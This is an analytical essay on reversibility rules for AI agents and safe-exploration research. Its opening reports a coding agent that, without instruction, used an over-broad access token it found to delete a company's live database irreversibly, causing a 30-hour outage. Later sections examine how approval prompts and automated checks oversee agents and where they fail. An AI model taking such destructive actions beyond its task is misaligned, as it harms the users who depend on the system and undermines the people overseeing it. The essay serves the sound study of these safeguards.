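PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers cannot operate without it. An AI agent deleted the live database that the company kept with Railway, a cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

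In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, in which nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. On the user's machine, it found an access token, which works like a password for programs. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. The agent used it to delete the storage volume holding the live database with a single command.

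Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older interface meant for programs, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo. Whether a deletion could be reversed therefore depended on how it was requested.

The two accounts differ about the backups. Crane wrote that the command deleted all the volume-level backups along with the database. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as fires, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered the database with all its data, but doesn't say which copy it used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message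 from Crane confirming that Railway had recovered the data.

The return probability depended on who was trying to restore the database. The agent had no way to do it and PocketOS could find none, but Railway could. A rule based on what the agent or its user could undo would have correctly treated the deletion as irreversible, because PocketOS could recover only if another company managed to restore the data.

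Recovering the data also didn't undo the interruption. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. As with the Iberian blackout, a model that recorded only the final state would show no harm.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. These changes would have let PocketOS restore its own database, but a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the delay has expired.

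### What approval prompts catch

A person who had read the agent's command before it ran could have refused it. But people who see many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

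An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with the agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped only six more.

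Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a problem for any rule that requires frequent approvals. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the reversibility classes would have required about 1.6 approvals per harmless task, so a user would reach 50 prompts after about 32 tasks.

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Undo matters more with this kind of supervision, because a person who steps in while the agent is working may be too late to prevent an action.

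### Reversibility and severity in developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists irreversible side effects as the most important ones to avoid. Under Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, the models should weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect.

The automated check in Claude Code also considers more than reversibility. According to Anthropic, it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Before a command that could discard unsaved code, it looks for any unsaved code that would be lost. It is also designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outsider. To send them, the user has to run the command personally or leave the mode that uses the check. This fits Waghmare and Sufi's view that no backup can undo a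 disclosure.

Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions with and without the automated check. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The scale combines severity and reversibility in one number, and these examples don't show how to score a harm that is severe but fully reversible, such as a long outage.

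Waghmare and Sufi write that an action can cause serious harm even if someone can compensate for it, and that their classes don't replace limits based on severity or on what the user has authorised.

Railway's repair shows why an agent needs to test for both severity and reversibility. Before April 2026, deleting a live database through Railway's API was severe and the customer could not undo it, so either test would have stopped it. Customers can now undo the deletion for 48 hours, so a rule based only on reversibility might let an agent delete the database and tell the user afterwards, while car rental firms lost access to their bookings. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by requiring approval for every change to a service's availability.

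## What can a reversibility rule guarantee?

The δ-safe condition for exploring robots mathematically guarantees that if someone recalls the robot at a random time, it can get home with probability at least δ. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that happens before the robot returns.

Even the guarantee of return depends on several assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel calculate the probability of return from the agent's belief about the world, so that belief has to be accurate. If a rover calculates a 99% chance of climbing out of a certain kind of crater, but half of these craters contain loose sand that traps it, the rover will get stuck on about half of its descents.

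Even when the rover's belief is correct, the rule guarantees only an average chance of return. If the rover knows that 5 craters in 100 have no way out, but can't tell which, entering one at random counts as safe at the 0.95 level because the rover can return from 95 of them. If it enters one of the other five, it cannot return.

Averaging over the recall time can hide even more. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall has the same chance, 1 − γ, of coming at each step. In their Mars runs γ was 0.999, which means an average wait of about 1,000 steps. Suppose a policy keeps the rover on open ground for 3,000 steps and then drives it into a pit for good. The recall comes before the pit with probability

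1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

so the policy is safe at 0.95, although it is certain to end in the pit if nobody recalls the rover first. Their program should avoid this particular pit, because it makes a new plan after every step.

The remaining assumptions concern what people choose and do. The state description has to include everything that matters, or the robot can return to its home state and leave a broken vase behind. The home state has to be worth returning to. Somebody also has to carry out the return, since the definition requires only that a return policy exists.

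### Why a list of safe states isn't enough

Moldovan and Abbeel show why the simpler approach of keeping the agent within a list of safe states fails. In their example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to reach a dead end.

The room with the wet floor has the same problem. If the robot makes one trip out and back, it passes the vase twice, and the vase stays whole with probability 0.9^2, or 81%. If the robot passes it 20 times, the probability is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Both policies use the same squares, so a list of allowed squares can't permit the single trip without also permitting the 20 passes.

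Another shortcut is to replace the robot's uncertainty with an average. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or always stays stuck, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability ½, so ten pushes succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. In reality, a stuck door stays stuck, so the robot has a 50% chance of getting out however often it pushes. On the simulated Mars terrain, a constraint based on averages did as badly as exploration with no safety constraint, even at a level of 0.98.

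The correct definition avoids these errors but is hard to compute. For example, the way home might lead through a row of gates with three doors each. Hidden switches control the doors, and a switch that opens a door at one gate may lock a door at another. To tell whether the agent has any chance of getting home, a program must determine whether some setting of the switches leaves at least one door open at every gate. Determining this is a standard computer science problem called 3SAT, and 50 switches have about 10^15 settings. Moldovan and Abbeel used this kind of construction to prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

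Their program therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It works with the averaged model but subtracts a correction for uncertainty from each step:

σ = Σ over next states s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)]) ]

Here P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′, which the agent doesn't know exactly, and E is the average over its belief. For the door, P is 0 or 1 and its average is ½, so "outside" and "still inside" each contribute −¼ and σ is −½. If v is the program's lower limit on the chance of getting out, then

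v = ½ × 1 + ½ × v − ½

which gives v = 0. The true chance is ½, so the program is too cautious, though it never overstates the chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the correction would be enough on their terrain. For the door, half the correction gives v = ½, which is exact.

This caution can rule out moves that are safe enough. In one of their grid worlds, an unseen square could have five heights, and one of them would block the way back. The risk was 20%, but the program counted it as 40%. It would therefore have refused the move at a required safety level of 0.7, although the actual chance of being able to return was 0.8.

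### A rover that needed two rules

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) reduce the computation by treating danger separately from movement. They assume that the robot knows where each move leads but doesn't know the safety value, r(s), which must never fall below a threshold, h. For a rover, the safety value might describe how steep a step is.

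Their program, SafeMDP, enters a state only if it can classify the state as safe, reach it in one step from the area it has already accepted, and get back to that area through safe states. It classifies a state s as safe if some accepted state s′ satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at s′, d is the distance between the two states, and L is the most the value can change per metre. If the estimate at one square is 6, the threshold is 0 and L is 2, every square within 3 metres counts as safe. The program then measures the accepted squares that could extend the safe area, starting with the one it is least sure about.

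Turchetta and colleagues proved that the robot never enters a state below the threshold, with a probability the user can set as high as desired. With the same probability, it explores everything it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes that the safety value changes smoothly, that measurement errors are limited, and that the robot starts in an area its designers know to be safe.

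They tested the program on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the threshold at 25, which allows a rise of about 47 centimetres per one-metre step. One corner of the area had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each version of the program ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe step.

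| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full program | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No return requirement | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Entered the crater and attempted an unsafe step |
| No preference for squares that extend the safe area | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe step after some exploration |

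The version without a threshold still checked that the rover could return. But its model of movement treated Mars as flat, so every location passed this check. The return requirement was useful only when the program also had information about which slopes were dangerous, and that information came from the engineers who had worked out what the rover could climb.

The theorem doesn't cover the run that explored over 80% of the area. Turchetta and colleagues used error margins of about 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls further than that below its mean about 8% of the time. For 525 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem's formula would require margins hundreds of times as wide. They explain that a guarantee for the whole run makes the program very conservative, because each step beyond the known safe area uses part of a "probability budget". They aimed for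 safety at each round instead, and note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same.

### A hundred outings at 99%

A guarantee for each step can become very weak over a long run. If a robot has a 99% chance of returning from each of 100 independent outings, its chance of returning from all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

For a 99% chance over all 100 outings, each one would need a return probability of about 0.9999.

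The outings may not be independent. Suppose one of 100 squares hides a trap, and the robot visits each square once. Each outing is 99% safe when considered alone, but the robot is certain to fall into the trap on one of them. If instead the only risk is a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would ruin every outing, the chance of returning from all 100 is 99%. So a 99% guarantee for each outing is compatible with anything from a 0 to 99% chance of returning from all of them.

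Frequent replanning can also change what the guarantee covers. Moldovan and Abbeel's program, as written, treats the rover's current square as home each time it replans. A safety level of 0.98 then applies to returning to that square, not to the landing site. If the rover makes 50 moves and can reverse each with an independent probability of 0.98, its chance of retracing all of them is about 36%.

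Acts that are perfectly reversible one at a time can also be irreversible together. Suppose a computer holds a file and one backup.

| What is left | Chance of having both copies again |
|---|---|
| File and backup | 1 |
| Backup only | 1 |
| File only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

A user who deletes only a file can restore it from its backup, and a user who deletes only the backup can copy the file again. A rule that compares each deletion separately with the starting state will therefore allow both. An agent can avoid this by checking the second deletion after making the first, because the second would then reduce the chance of recovering the file from 1 to 0.

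This precaution fails if two agents work at the same time. One may be deleting old files while the other deletes old backups. If both check before either deletes anything, each finds the other copy still there, and both copies are then lost. To prevent this, the system has to make one agent wait or check the two deletions together. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 possible acts have about a million combinations.

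### The price of a mistake that gets undone

Even a certain return doesn't limit how much harm happens first. To get a limit, we can add up what a mistake costs until someone has put it right. If the harm never exceeds h per hour, then

damage ≤ h × (t₁ + t₂) + c + m

where t₁ is the time until someone notices the mistake, t₂ is the time it then takes to restore the earlier state, c is the cost of the repair, and m is the harm that remains afterwards.

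Suppose an agent disables a booking system, which loses its owner up to $1,000 an hour. The staff notice after 6 hours, restore the system in 2 more and spend $500 on the repair. If no harm remains, the damage is at most

1,000 × (6 + 2) + 500 + 0 = $8,500

The return probability was 1 throughout. It would still be 1 if nobody noticed the problem over a 63-hour weekend, but the limit would rise to $65,500. Better monitoring can lower the limit more than a faster undo can. In the original case, noticing the problem after one hour instead of six would lower it by $5,000, while instant restoration would lower it by $2,000.

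The limit on total damage depends on the cap on hourly harm. If the loss is $1,000 in the first hour and doubles every hour, as it might while a false report spreads, the total over 8 hours is $255,000 before repairs. Without a cap, the damage has no limit, however quickly people can restore the earlier state. This is why a guaranteed return in ten steps did so little to protect the patient in the hoist.

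Moldovan and Abbeel's stricter variant, which requires a return within a fixed number of steps, limits t₂. The time until recall corresponds roughly to t₁. Their condition has no counterpart to h, c or m, so a designer has to get those figures from people who know what an outage or an injury would do. If someone has lost their home over a false debt, m may be the largest figure.

An uncertain return adds another term. If there is a 1% chance that the owner never gets the booking system back, and that would cost $1 million, the expected damage is at most

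0.99 × 8,500 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $18,415

More than half of the expected harm comes from the 1% chance that the return fails. So even when a return is very likely, most of the expected harm can come from the rare cases where it fails.

### When the undo is built in

A system that can undo a mistake immediately keeps t₁ and t₂ close to zero. *Learning to Undo* combined such a rollback system with a penalty for steps that seemed hard to reverse. Sorstkins and colleagues tested each part separately in CliffWalking and in Taxi, a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place.

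| Version | CliffWalking score | Falls per episode | Taxi score | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full system | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The rollback alone did slightly better than the full system. The penalty alone made the agents slightly worse than ordinary learning, because it also discouraged harmless or necessary steps. Sorstkins and colleagues recommend using such a penalty sparingly, and only with a rollback.

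The scores depend on how the experiment counted mistakes. In Taxi, the agent loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and it gains 20 for a delivery. The full system rolled back 111.5 steps per episode, and its average score matches the reported numbers of steps, illegal actions and deliveries if the rolled-back steps carried no penalty. The number of rolled-back steps is almost the same as the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning, so the agent probably kept attempting illegal actions about as often. If each rolled-back step had carried a 10-point penalty, the score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than with ordinary learning.

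Not penalizing these steps is reasonable if a move that is later undone does no harm. It would be wrong for a robot that hurts someone before its program reverses the movement. CliffWalking also has no irreversible accidents, since an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start to try again.

### Errors that nobody can undo

If an error can't be undone, the agent has to avoid making it. The theory of asking for help treats this as a problem about total risk. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues defined an agent's overall safety over T steps as

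μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where each μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Because each chance already takes the earlier steps into account, the product is correct even if the risks are related.

Their proof that an agent can't, in general, avoid catastrophe with only occasional help shows how tiny risks accumulate. They place all possible situations on a line and divide it into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other.

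Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks for help only 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong steps. If each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.00001

even though the mentor would have avoided it with certainty. A check that ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 would have allowed most of these steps.

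The positive results depend on situations resembling one another. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an extra risk of at most L times the distance between the two. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on otherwise similar X-rays should carry similar risks of cancer. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when its situation is too far from the nearest one with a relevant answer. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance limits how dangerous each one can be. Over longer horizons, the agent asks for help at smaller distances, so the gap between its total risk and the mentor's approaches zero.

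This is a much stronger result than a fixed chance of safety at each step, but it requires the agent to observe the whole state and recognise unfamiliar situations without error. The agent also has to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from, and the mentor has to answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward in their 2025 paper, but they write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

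*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that requires weaker assumptions about the world but far more computation. The agent keeps a set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β (here a degree of pessimism, not a penalty weight). It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models, or lets a mentor act if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

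Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and only the least likely one predicts that pressing a button would be disastrous. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models, whose probabilities add up to 96%, and may press the button. With β = 0.97, it has to consider all three and does not press the button.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. If an event has not happened before, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

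1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially assigned to the true world model, and c is the initial probability of a second model divided by w. The second model matches the true one until the event happens, after which all reward stops forever. The agent's experience can't rule this model out before the event, because until then both models make the same predictions. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to include the second model, causing the event looks worthless to it.

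The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even know that it is possible, which was also the main attraction of a reversibility rule. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action could help, because the agent would assign a much higher probability to the true model by the time it started acting.

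The theorem holds only if the true world is among the agent's models and a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The mentor also has to avoid the event, since the theorem allows the mentor to cause it. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they can't say how soon. They note that no general limit on the total shortfall is possible in a world that may contain traps.

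The theorem also doesn't distinguish harmful events from useful ones. If nobody had ever broken an egg in the robot cook's kitchen, a sufficiently pessimistic cook would probably leave breaking the first one to its mentor, however useful the omelette would be. Once the mentor had broken an egg, the theorem would no longer rule out the cook breaking eggs itself.
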